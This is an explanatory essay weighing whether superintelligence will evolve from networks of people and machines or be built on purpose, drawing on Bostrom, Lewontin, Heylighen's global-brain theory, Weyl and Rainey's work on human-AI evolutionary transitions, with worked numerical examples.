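# Will superintelligence evolve out of human-machine systems or be built on purpose?

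## What the question asks

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human cognitive ability in nearly all fields. People who discuss it usually picture a single machine that engineers build on purpose. Others expect the first superintelligence to be a network, a firm or a whole society of people and machines, produced by competition without anyone having planned it.

An insurance company might start by letting an AI model draft letters to claimants, because a rival has cut its costs that way. The next year the model settles small claims on its own. Later, AI agents (AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools) set prices, choose which risks to cover and bargain with other firms' agents, while a few dozen people approve budgets, deal with the regulator and step in when something odd happens. The directors approve each step, usually because competitors have already taken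 it. After ten years the company may well price risk better than any insurer before it. When, if ever, would the company as a whole, including its people, software and procedures, count as superintelligent? And who would have designed it, if the directors approved every step but nobody planned the overall result?

Such a company is a human-machine system, meaning people, software and institutions that solve problems together. The term covers anything from one person with an AI model to the whole internet.

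### Forms of superintelligence, and how high to set the bar

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Its builders can improve it by adding intellects or organising them better, and it does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

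If the insurer became superintelligent at all, it would start as a collective. It might not remain one, since Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. A collective of people and machines might build a single superior machine, and then both expectations would come true, one after the other.

Collectives also have weaknesses that a single fast mind lacks, because their members have to communicate and some tasks can't be divided. In the reading-group guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. An advantage of groups is that they bring together people who know different things. It is hard to say how much ability a group gains as it grows. In the discussion under the guide, one commenter reported,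 from his own lists of important advances, that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A count of discoveries cannot show which explanation is right, and the commenter did not include his data.

"Far beyond human ability" also leaves open which humans. There are at least three places to put the bar.

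The lowest standard for superintelligence is that a system outperforms any single person. Many organisations already meet it in their own line of work. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* cites a large accounting firm, which does cognitive work faster than any one accountant could. Anyone who accepts this standard can agree with the economist Glen Weyl that superintelligence already exists, and it clearly arose without an overall plan.

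The middle bar is to outperform every existing organisation at the things organisations do well, such as running a research programme or a supply chain. Bostrom's threshold for collective superintelligence is similar but broader, requiring a system to vastly outperform every present-day collective across many general domains. He tied the comparison to the early twenty-first century because humanity's collective ability has grown so much that today's level might seem close to superintelligent by Stone Age standards. Human-machine systems have a head start on the middle bar because they begin as organisations and add machines, while a machine on its own has to match the organisation's existing knowledge.

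Under the highest bar, a system must outperform the best people and the best organisations in nearly every field, including those where committees do badly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets this bar above what tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts could achieve by working on one problem for ten years. At this level, the head start may not matter, and the answer depends heavily on whether people still add anything to what the machines do.

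So the answer depends on the threshold for calling something superintelligent. At the lowest threshold, superintelligence evolved long ago. At a middle one, it seems most likely to come from human-machine systems. At the highest, the question is open. Two writers can seem to disagree about the future when they are only using different thresholds.

### Three meanings of "by necessity"

The claim that a human-machine superintelligence will come "by necessity" can be based on the difficulty of problems, on competition or on natural selection. Proponents easily switch between these arguments, but evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

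Some problems may be so large, or require such scattered knowledge, that only a collective including people can solve them. Testing this claim requires comparing people working with machines against machines alone, on the same problems and with similar resources. If the machines alone do as well, the claim fails for that class of problem. Even if the claim holds, the need for such a collective doesn't guarantee that one will emerge, since problems can go unsolved for centuries.

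Competition may compel an actor to adopt AI, as in the insurer's case. This pressure is the loss the actor expects if it declines what its rivals adopt, and it works by influencing the actor's choices. The relevant evidence is what happens to those who refuse, and whether rivals have ever managed to hold back together. A mistaken fear of loss can push a board as hard as a justified one, so a rush to adopt AI does not show that AI made the adopters better at anything.

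Natural selection may produce superintelligence. In selection, a population changes because some variants persist or multiply more than others. Showing that this is happening requires facts about a whole population over time: how its members differ, which of them last or get copied, and whether the copies resemble the originals.

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea. A population that meets the conditions will evolve, but whether a given population meets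 them is a separate question.

Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. Suppose strain A divides every 20 minutes and strain B every 30. In an hour, A doubles three times and B twice, so the ratio of A to B doubles hourly. If they start in equal numbers, A makes up two thirds of the population after one hour, four fifths after two and about 97 per cent after five. This shift stops if any one condition is removed. With a single strain, there is no variation to select from. If both strains divide at the same rate, their shares stay constant. If a cell's rate of division is unrelated to its parent's, the descendants of fast cells divide no faster than other cells.

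In the example, neither strain takes anything from the other, and Lewontin himself concluded that competition for a scarce resource is not an essential part of the argument. Competition can also change firms without selection. If every insurer in a country installs the same pricing system in the same year because it fears the others, competition has changed all of them, but no selection has occurred, because no firm has failed or multiplied. Showing that firms feel forced to adopt AI is therefore not enough to show that they evolve.

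People are tempted to apply the scheme to firms and software because it is so general. Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open and expressly allowed for cultural inheritance, so anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits may evolve. He described test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues got bare RNA molecules to evolve. When the mixture contained an inhibiting chemical, a resistant mutant doubled in 2.0 minutes and the original in 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on its surroundings. But Lewontin also warned that biologists had accepted selection on units other than the individual organism with almost no direct evidence, and this warning applies at least as strongly to companies.

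### Major evolutionary transitions

Selection can act on two levels at once and favor opposite outcomes. Lewontin discusses a fungus in which a mutant particle crowds out its normal counterpart inside the cell, but a fungus with only the mutant particle dies. Similarly, what is good for a department or a software supplier may be bad for the firm as a whole.

A major evolutionary transition is, roughly, an event in which independent units become parts of a larger whole that then dominates them. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea in 1995. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they were describing changes in how living things store and transmit information. They also noted that units that could replicate independently before the transition can afterwards replicate only as parts of a larger unit. For example, the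 complex cell, the kind that makes up animals and plants, most likely descends from a bacterium and an archaeon (another sort of single-celled organism) that once lived and reproduced separately. Biologists call this kind of event a transition in individuality. Once it is complete, according to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, the new whole becomes the unit of selection, and selection no longer acts on the parts individually.

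The parts may be alike, as when cells form a body, or unlike, as in the complex cell. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, calls the first kind of union "fraternal" and the second "egalitarian", a term that here has nothing to do with fairness. A union of people with AI would have to be egalitarian. It would also have to become an individual, which *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* defines as a discrete thing whose interdependent parts act together towards common reproductive goals, with little internal conflict. The insurer is far from meeting this definition, since its staff can resign and its software supplier can sell the same model to every rival. The original 1995 list did include the rise of human societies with language, but critics objected that free-living people had not merged into individuals of a higher kind.

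### Selection, self-organisation and design

Order that nobody planned can come from self-organisation as well as selection. In self-organisation, order arises from local interactions. For example, a footpath forms across a lawn because each walker prefers grass that others have already flattened. This doesn't require selection, since the path leaves no offspring and there need not be a population of paths. Design differs from both because somebody has the result in mind beforehand.

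Real technologies mix all of these. Engineers designed the internet's protocols, but the pattern of links between its sites grew out of millions of separate decisions. Services that users abandoned disappeared, and newcomers copied the survivors. In the insurer's case, a laboratory designed the model and the directors designed the departments, but perhaps nobody designed the habits that the insurer's agents and its rivals' agents fall into when they bargain. Whether a system like this was designed seldom has a single answer, so it is more useful to ask which of its abilities somebody intended.

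### Butler, Licklider and Vinge

The English novelist Samuel Butler took both sides of the argument within about two years, in New Zealand newspaper articles collected in *Canterbury Pieces*. In "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863), he proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. In his example, the pocket watch descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He concluded that people were making their own successors and would become to machines what dogs and horses are to people, though he acknowledged that machines could not yet reproduce without human help. In "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865), he called it a mistake to treat machines as creatures in their own right. He now described them as extra limbs, and a person equipped with them as a new and more complex organism. Both arguments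 should be read with some caution, because Butler enjoyed defending outrageous theses. In a letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he explained that the chapter on machines in his novel *Erewhon* was only meant to show how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition.

Unlike Butler, who reasoned from selection, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that people cannot even formulate some problems without a computer's help. He compared people and computers to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. People would set the goals, "at least in the early years". He conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed that the partnership might last ten years or five hundred. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist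 Vernor Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence was much easier than building a mind from scratch, and observed that most developers working on amplification did not recognise that they were doing so. He also argued that competition would defeat laws against such advances, because each one gives so great an advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets it first.

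Their successors hold four main positions. Some, including Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect superhuman ability to grow, as a city does, from interactions between billions of people and even more AI agents. Others think that people and the AI they depend on could become a single unit of natural selection, a change known as a transition in individuality. A more pessimistic group expects selection to favour the machines over the people. Many still expect people to deliberately build a machine that then designs better machines than people can, as the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965.

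## The case for a superintelligence made of people and machines together

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, expects the first superintelligence to be a "global brain", meaning all people and their devices solving problems together over the internet. In *Return to Eden* (2013), he accepts that technology will set off an explosion of intelligence but denies that it will happen inside a single AI system. The global brain he describes would know whatever it needed to solve humanity's problems, be available anywhere at any time, provide any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Extrapolating from existing trends, he thought it likely to achieve all this within a few decades.

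### Why Heylighen expects a network

Heylighen had given his reason a year earlier in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had analysed Good's idea of a machine that designs ever better machines. Heylighen objected on the basis of embodied cognition, the view that thinking grows out of acting on the world and sensing what happens next. A child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things. His argument runs roughly like this:

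1. Intelligence depends on rich, two-way interaction with the world.
2. A program that improves itself in isolation has no such interaction.
3. So a program of that kind cannot become superhumanly intelligent, however often it rewrites itself.
4. A network of people, computers and other technologies has plenty of interaction, because its members see, handle and discuss things all day.
5. So superhuman intelligence can emerge only in such a network.

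The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. If true, the premises rule out a superintelligence that develops in isolation from the world, but not a single AI system with cameras, robots, laboratory equipment and an internet connection. Such a system would interact with the world itself and wouldn't need people as members.

AI developers don't seal their systems off in any case. An AI agent in 2026 can search the web, run a program it has just written, read the error message and try again. Evans and colleagues mention OpenClaw, a platform for agents that stay on a user's computer, and Moltbook, a social network for agents. These interactions are two-way, although mostly with text and software, and an agent can act and see the result far more times in a day than a person handling physical objects can.

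Heylighen thought more was needed than a loop of action and feedback. In the discussion under *Towards a Global Brain* (2014), a summary of a talk he gave, he agreed that engineers can easily make a machine pursue goals. But he wrote that robots lacked the intuition that lets people anticipate what might follow from a situation and feel whether it would be good or bad. He thought a machine without this intuition could never pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Language models are strong evidence against this view. They have no bodies and learned mostly from text, yet people often cannot tell them from a human in short written conversations. Either the models have acquired something like this intuition without a body, or the test doesn't require it.

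Evans and colleagues offer a way to defend the premise. They argue that language models absorb social intelligence that people have already written down, because developers train them on the accumulated writing of human societies. A model trained on a thousand accounts of moving furniture, for example, has learned from the physical experience of the people who moved it. Such a model was never isolated, so Heylighen could say that it has belonged to the global brain from the start.

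This reply explains where the ability came from, but the forecast is about where more will come from. Developers have since improved models by rewarding them only for getting the right answer to reasoning problems, a method that Evans and colleagues discuss. People still write many of the problems and decide what counts as correct, but no person has to share an experience with the model each time it improves.

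The premise is strongest for questions that only physical tests can answer, such as whether a drug is safe or a new alloy cracks in the cold. For now, running those tests usually requires people, hospitals and factories. That is a good reason to expect an early superintelligence to depend on human institutions, but not to expect the dependence to be permanent, since machines might also come to run the tests.

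### How problems travel through the network

Heylighen also needs to explain how billions of people and devices could think together without anyone directing them. His answer, in *Challenge Propagation*, starts from neural networks, where activity spreads from one unit to the units connected to it. In his version, "challenges" spread between agents. A challenge is anything that prompts an agent to act, such as a problem, a question or an opportunity, and an agent can be a person, an organisation, a program or a device. In a passage quoted in a reader's summary of the paper, Heylighen follows a single problem through many solvers, whereas research on problem solving usually looks at an individual solver.

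Each agent has links of different strengths to other agents. An agent that receives a challenge deals with as much of it as it can and passes on the rest. The link that brought the challenge grows stronger if the receiver benefits from it and weaker if not. Over time, challenges should tend to flow towards agents that can do something with them.

Suppose an insurer receives a claim for a house with a cracked wall, and settling it takes 10 units of work. A claims handler can do 2 of them by checking the policy. An AI model can do 3 by estimating the repair cost from photographs. A structural engineer can do the other 5 by finding out why the wall cracked. A lawyer can do none of them and doesn't pass the claim on. The handler can send the claim to the model or the lawyer, and the model can send it to the engineer or the lawyer. Each receiver earns a fee for every unit it completes and wastes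 time on a claim it can't help with.

All four links start with a weight of 1. A sender chooses between two links in proportion to their weights, so the chance that it picks the useful one is

useful weight ÷ (useful weight + useless weight).

Heylighen's rule, as stated above, gives only the direction in which a link changes. For simplicity, this example doubles a link's weight each time the receiver benefits and halves it otherwise. At first, the handler has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the model, and the model has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the engineer, so a quarter of claims reach the engineer. Once each link has carried one claim, the useful links weigh 2 and the useless ones 0.5. The chance of a good choice at each step is now 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80 per cent, so 64 per cent of claims reach the engineer.

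| Claims each link has carried | Chance of a good choice at each step | Claims that reach the engineer | Average work completed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 4.75 |
| 1 | 80% | 64% | 7.6 |
| 2 | 94% | 89% | 9.25 |

The average in the last column counts the handler's 2 units on every claim, the model's 3 on claims that reach it, and the engineer's 5 on claims that reach the engineer. The average nearly doubles, although nobody in the network has learned anything about walls and nobody has drawn up a procedure. Only the links have improved, which is why Heylighen says that distributed intelligence isn't located in any one person or computer.

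With these four agents, though, the average can never exceed 10, or 5 without the engineer, however long the links adjust. Strengthening links directs problems to agents that already have the skills to solve them. Heylighen does expect the global brain to help people develop their abilities and create new knowledge, but that would take a process beyond strengthening links. He also argued in the 2014 discussion that self-organising networks are very robust, because other parts take over from damaged ones. On Wikipedia, for example, someone usually steps in when a contributor stops. This works as long as enough others are able and willing to do the job, and one commenter pointed out that some members are hubs that the rest depend on.

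A more serious weakness is that links grow when the receiver benefits, whether or not anyone solves the problem, so the rule that improved the network can also make it worse. Suppose the lawyer starts charging a fee for every file, including those in the drawer. The lawyer now benefits from each claim, so the links to the lawyer double too. If claims happen to go both ways equally often, all the weights stay equal and the average stays at 4.75. But if the handler's first three claims happen to go to the lawyer, that link weighs 8 against 1, the lawyer has an 89 per cent chance of getting the next claim, and the network becomes worse at its job.

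A commenter on the talk raised a similar worry, asking whether the spam and false information on the web might add up to "collective stupidity". Heylighen replied that people gain nothing from spam and so come to trust its senders less. This is a fair answer about spam, but people often enjoy false stories and pass them on, and then the rule strengthens the links that carry them. In *Return to Eden*, Heylighen had already listed "psychological parasites", which make people lose touch with reality, among the dangers on the way to a global brain, and had suggested a "global immune system" as one precaution. To stop a falsehood that people like, such a system would have to override what individual people find rewarding, so it would need more than the rule for strengthening links.

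Heylighen's group was also building a large simulation of the process. One audience member thought it supported only the fairly uncontroversial assumption that coordination brings benefits. The same complaint applies to the insurance example, and to any model in which the modeller decides who benefits from what. Neither the simulation nor the insurance example shows that links on the real internet grow in proportion to how useful they are.

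Some of the audience doubted that a network could be a mind at all, and one person asked whether a collective can have a migraine. This doubt doesn't matter if superintelligence is defined by ability, but a related question does. Heylighen had said that a laptop has no goals of its own and merely extends its user's mind, as a telescope extends eyesight. A commenter then asked why the whole web shouldn't count as an extension of many human minds, in which case there would be no global mind, only people with good tools. That view is harder to defend now that some of those tools are AI agents, which are not much like telescopes because they can work through a task overnight and choose their own intermediate steps.

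### Needing intelligence and getting it

Even if links adjust as Heylighen describes, something has to drive the process all the way to superintelligence. In *The global superorganism* (2007), he argues that society's own complexity drives it. Technology reduces friction, so interactions become more complex and some processes less stable. A bank's failure in one country can harm pensions in another within days. Society therefore needs a greater capacity to process information and control events, and Heylighen writes that creating an intelligent global computer network provides it.

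The argument is weak where it moves from needing the capacity to getting it. In the thirteenth century BC, clerks in the palaces of Mycenaean Greece kept accounts of sheep, grain and bronze in a script called Linear B. The palaces fell around 1200 BC, for reasons historians still dispute. The survivors presumably needed good records and central stores more than ever, but the script disappeared, and Greece went without writing for some four centuries.

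A defender of Heylighen could reply that the Greeks did get writing back, by adapting the Phoenicians' alphabet, and that in the long run societies that solve their problems replace those that don't. But this argument depends on there being many societies, so that some can fail while others carry on. There would be only one global brain, so if the first worldwide society fails to develop the intelligence it needs, there will be no other society to learn from or to take its place.

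In Heylighen's own account, selection acts on links and habits of cooperation inside the network, so it doesn't need rival planets. He has also supplied the main objection to this account. In a 1995 paper with the psychologist Donald Campbell, which he summarises in *Scientific Publications Francis Heylighen*, he argued that similar systems tend to get into competition in which they lose more between them than they gain, which keeps them from reaching what would be best for the group. He had earlier used the prisoner's dilemma to make a similar point. Suppose two insurers could each share their flood data, at a cost of 2 to the firm that shares and a gain of 3 to the other. If both share, each comes out 1 ahead. But whatever the other does, a firm saves 2 by keeping its data to itself, so neither shares, even though both know they would be better off if they both did.

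Heylighen and Campbell reviewed four ways in which societies limit such competition: people watch one another, they restrain themselves, the law punishes them, or markets reward cooperation. They judged that these controls had produced only a weakly integrated human society, and they expected the path to global integration to be "long and difficult". Eighteen years later, Heylighen expected the global brain within a few decades. The spread of the internet in between justifies some of this optimism, because it made coordination much easier. But it did little to solve the two insurers' problem, which was not caused by difficulty in sending files.

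Heylighen doesn't seem to think that people should just wait. In *The offer network protocol* (2016), he proposed that people develop a system to match the offers and needs of people and machines across the internet, to help tackle problems such as scarcity, pollution and poor governance. This is perhaps the best answer to the objection, since people who notice a need can set out to meet it. It also changes the forecast, because a global brain that depends on somebody carrying out a roadmap is partly a design project, which can fail or go unfunded. Heylighen calls the scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and offers it as a counterweight to predictions of doom, which in his view neglect the power and the limits of self-organisation.

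### Last and Goertzel

Cadell Last, who worked with Heylighen at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, extends the theory with a history of metasystem transitions, which, like major evolutionary transitions, bring separate systems together under a higher level of organisation. In *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, Last (2015) counts three in human history and credits them to new information media together with new sources of energy. He suggests that the internet and renewable energy could bring about a fourth. Energy plays a much larger part here than in Heylighen's account of challenges and links. This makes Last's theory a little easier to test, since a global brain that arrived without an energy transition would count against it.

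The two also differ over politics. In *Global Commons in the Global Brain* (2016), Last called for people to guide a transition to a world beyond capitalism and nation states, with networks that follow neither market nor state logic, though his *Global Brain* (2020) still describes a self-organising superintelligence. Heylighen's 1995 paper had included both law and markets among the means of keeping cooperation going, and Last's proposal would have to replace them with something else.

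Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who co-edited the book in which *Return to Eden* appeared, doesn't treat an engineered mind and a global brain as alternatives. He has spent much of his career trying to build a general AI on purpose. His *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, discusses Bostrom's fears alongside the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum (who also writes as Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas. They think intelligence grows through self-organisation as it interacts with surroundings that also change, and has no fixed reward to maximise. Goertzel therefore sees the danger of a machine with one fixed goal as a problem with a particular way of building AI. Heylighen argues that a lone machine wouldn't work, whereas Goertzel thinks it might work and needn't be so frightening. The philosopher Schneider (2024) argues that many people are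 already becoming nodes in a global brain, but is more worried about who controls it.

### The argument from earlier leaps in intelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who all work in a Google research team, also reason from history but go back further than Last. They claim that each earlier "intelligence explosion" created a larger social unit of thought rather than upgrading individual brains. Among primates, they write, intelligence rose with the size of the social group and not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to work it all out again. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of this shared intelligence into institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy,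 and say that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

In their account, AI is the next step in the series, and trillions of agents would eventually take part. People would move in and out of groups of people and AIs many times a day. In some groups one person would direct many agents, while in others one AI would serve many people. They call the rival picture of a single, self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong".

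Three earlier leaps are weak evidence for "almost certainly". Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much confidence they could support. If something has happened on *k* of *n* occasions and nothing else is known about it, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). For three leaps out of three, that is four fifths, or 80 per cent. But the rule assumes that nobody has left out the cases that went the other way, and there are at least two candidates. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over about three million years, which looks very much like an upgrade to individual hardware. Written numerals let one clerk do sums that nobody could do in their head, which improved individuals without making the group any larger. If both count, the record is three leaps out of five, and the rule gives four sevenths, or 57 per cent, which is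 only slightly better than even odds.

Last's list is different again, with three transitions within human history alone, which he explains by media and energy. The biologists' original list of major transitions, which Evans and colleagues cite as a model, covers the whole history of life. Because each author can divide the pattern differently, it is weak evidence about the next transition, even if every list is reasonable for its own purpose.

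Evans and colleagues could reply that brains grew because social life demanded it, which is the idea behind their claim about primates. Biologists still argue about this, and some comparisons across primate species suggest that diet matters more than group size. But even if the social explanation is right, the pressures of group life produced better individual brains. Competition between AI firms could similarly lead one of them to build a single machine that outperformed all the others, so a social cause could still produce a superintelligence that is one system.

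The bigger problem is that in earlier leaps, organising existing minds was the only route to more intelligence. Sumerians couldn't build a better scribe, so they could only manage the grain stores more intelligently by organising the scribes they had. Engineers can now improve individual minds directly. Since no earlier leap offered both routes, we can't tell from the series which one wins when both are available.

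Evans and colleagues also reply that even a seemingly single model is a society inside. They point to reasoning models that began to produce something like internal debates when developers rewarded them only for accuracy. But if that counts as a society, so would the lone superintelligent machine they argue against, and their forecast could hardly fail. Their example of what is coming, an agent that copies itself, gives the copies subtasks and combines their results, has the same problem. A thousand copies of one model working for one company may be a collective in Bostrom's sense, but a laboratory could build and own all of it.

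The historical argument is also weaker evidence about the role of people than it first seems. If there were a trillion agents, eight billion people would make up about 0.8 per cent of the minds in the system. Earlier institutions kept people in every role because nothing else could fill those roles. Evans and colleagues say that people will remain in the loop, but their series gives no reason why people must. They also don't expect the new society to organise itself entirely. They want developers to draw on a century of research on teams to design features such as hierarchy, the division of labour and constructive conflict, and to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves.

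### Weyl and superintelligence as an old institution

If a Sumerian accounting system was more intelligent than its scribe, superintelligence might not be new. Heylighen seems to accept something like this. A listener who spoke to him after his 2014 talk reported him as saying that the global brain had long existed and that the web had only added to its abilities. Glen Weyl goes further. He said in a talk, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are all superintelligences because they have capabilities that people don't have on their own.

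Weyl's examples concern what the members of a group know about one another and about the whole. One is common knowledge, which is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone else knows, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everybody can see that the emperor is naked. When the child laughs, they all learn that the others see it too, and only then can they act on it together. Weyl also described *kaizen*, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers couldn't teach every worker everything about making a car, so they chose the information that seemed most relevant to each step, and the workers used it to improve that step. As in the insurance example, a better flow of information made the group more capable.

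A car company meets the lowest bar for superintelligence, because nobody can build a modern car alone. It falls short of the middle bar, because it does badly at most things other than making cars. Weyl's claim therefore holds only at the lowest bar, and the Catholic Church's centuries of existence offer little reassurance to someone worried about systems far above that bar.

Weyl would probably reject the ranking. When asked how he defines intelligence in technological systems, he said that completing a task in a human-like way matters less than whether a system monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by an internal logic. On this account, how a system adapts matters more than how strong it is. That is a reasonable account of intelligence, but even a bacterium adjusts to its surroundings. To define superintelligence, the account would also have to say how much better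 than a person a system must be at adapting. Democracies don't obviously pass such a test. Weyl himself said that social media has deepened polarisation in Western cultures and undermined common knowledge.

He also makes a more practical claim, which doesn't depend on where anyone sets the threshold for superintelligence. He said that when engineers separate digital systems from people, the systems become dangerous, because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable, and less useful, because they no longer fit into how people produce things. This resembles Heylighen's premise about interaction with the world, with people as the most important part of that world. The *kaizen* workers were worth consulting because they knew things about their own step that the managers didn't. An AI system gains from people in the same way as long as they know something that it can't find out more easily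 by itself.

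## The case that people and AI could become one unit of natural selection

People who are part of a system only because of what they know can lose their place once the machines can supply the same knowledge. Biology has examples of a stronger bond. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a human cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria. They can no longer separate from their host, because they multiply only inside cells and reach the next generation only in an egg. Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, thinks people and AI could come to depend on each other in a similar way. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes how a person and a personal AI system might start to reproduce as a pair, so that natural selection acts on the two together. He later called such a pair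 a composite, a word that also fits an organisation and the AI it depends on.

People and AI becoming one unit of natural selection would be a transition in individuality, of which there are two types. In a fraternal transition, similar units join, and the difficulty is getting the group to reproduce. The cells of a body are almost identical, so if bodies can produce new bodies at all, the new ones will resemble the old. In an egalitarian transition, different units join. The partners could already reproduce separately, so the difficulty is heredity, because the offspring pair will resemble the parent pair only if the same kinds of partner stay together from one generation to the next.

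### Scaffolds

Selection among groups can't explain how groups first came to reproduce, because it requires groups that already reproduce and pass on their traits. Rainey proposes that a group's surroundings can supply the abilities it lacks, and he calls such an outside condition a scaffold.

His example is a pond of bacteria that need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface. The bacteria can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed, and its descendants grow into a mat. Eventually the mat becomes too heavy and dies, and a cell from another reed drifts over and starts a new one. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats apart, so the mats can differ. An empty reed gives a surviving mat room to leave offspring, and because a single cell founds each mat, the new mat resembles the one that the cell came from. The reeds therefore allow the mats to meet all of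 Lewontin's conditions for evolution, even though the cells have not evolved to live in groups. Over many rounds, cells that grow a little more slowly but build longer-lasting mats can outcompete faster cells whose mats soon die.

Rainey reports an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell on partners that are not alike. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in a fluorescent protein, which made one strain glow green and the other red. An even mixture of the two looks yellow. They put equal numbers of each strain into 60 wells on a plastic plate, and every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities whose colour was closest to yellow. From each of these, they moved two samples of about 100 cells into fresh wells, one sample per well, which brought the number back to 60. They repeated this for 35 cycles, or about ten weeks. In a control, they kept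 30 communities chosen at random each cycle.

The green strain grew faster, and in the control it took over every community. Where the experimenters selected communities for colour, the communities stayed yellow, because selection among communities outweighed selection among cells.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the ratio of green to red cells rises by a factor of 1.2 in each cycle. If nothing counteracts this, an even mixture will contain 1.2³⁵, or about 590, green cells for every red one after 35 cycles, and a sample of 100 cells will usually contain no red ones. But samples vary by chance. A sample of 100 cells from an even mixture contains 50 green cells on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so a sample of 45 green and 55 red is not unusual. In a well that starts with that sample, the ratio rises from 0.82 to 0.98 in one cycle, which makes the well almost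 perfectly yellow. The experimenters keep the wells that end up closest to an even mixture, which are the ones that started with slightly too little green.

Rogers and McConnell showed that a scaffold can hold two unlike partners together for as long as somebody maintains it, which is less than Rainey needs. The experimenters decided what counted as success and did all the copying, and no interaction between the red and green cells kept the mixture even. Rainey expects continued selection to favour cells that keep it even themselves, such as red cells that stick to green ones. A theoretical model that he cites produced communities that went on correcting their own mixture after the scaffold had gone, but the bacteria in the wells had not reached that stage.

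### Why societies make poor organisms

Rainey thinks a scaffold could in principle turn human societies into units of selection, but would fail in practice. Societies differ from one another, but unlike beehives, they don't leave offspring that resemble them. He compares one society displacing another to grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in parts of the United Kingdom. Political and religious ideas also spread between societies, which blurs their differences.

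A government could try to impose what is missing by assigning everyone to a group, forbidding people to move or have children outside it, splitting every group that reached some target in two, and replacing failed groups with the new ones. But the members of a group would differ genetically, so a new group might not resemble the one it came from. Each member would also gain by breaking rules that were burdensome to follow. Somebody outside the groups would therefore have to enforce the rules forever, and Rainey finds it hard to imagine who could. The problem would disappear only if each group had the equivalent of a queen bee who bore all its children, which he considers infinitely unlikely and horrific.

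Other biologists are less sure that human groups can be ruled out as units of natural selection. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue in which Rainey's paper appeared, describes a model by Andersson and Czárán, who think that closed groups of people with their own culture were already a kind of proto-organism more than half a million years ago. If so, a shared culture may do for people some of what kinship does for bees, and Rainey may have dismissed human groups too quickly. But people today change jobs, countries and religions, so a closed tribe is a poor model for a modern group such as an insurance company.

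### Handing an AI system from parent to child

A person with an AI system needs a much simpler scaffold, because people already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Rainey proposes a rule that everybody must have an AI device and that parents must copy its contents to their children's devices. Suppose a mother's system has learned over twenty years how to keep her healthy, find her work and calm her down after an argument. Her daughter's device would start with everything it had learned. Families would then differ in both their genes and their AI, and children would inherit both. If some combinations of genes and AI led to more surviving children than others, selection would act on the combination.

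Parents already do part of this when they give a child their old phone with its apps and subscriptions still on it. At first only the device would depend on the partnership, since people can live without phones. Rainey expects selection to make the dependence mutual, after which nobody would need to enforce the rule.

He also thinks inheriting AI from a single parent would work best. Mitochondria normally come from the mother alone, and he reasons that competing lines of them in one child would be likely to cause harm. He worries more that a state or a religious group could add algorithms that steer people towards its own goals, which later generations would then inherit.

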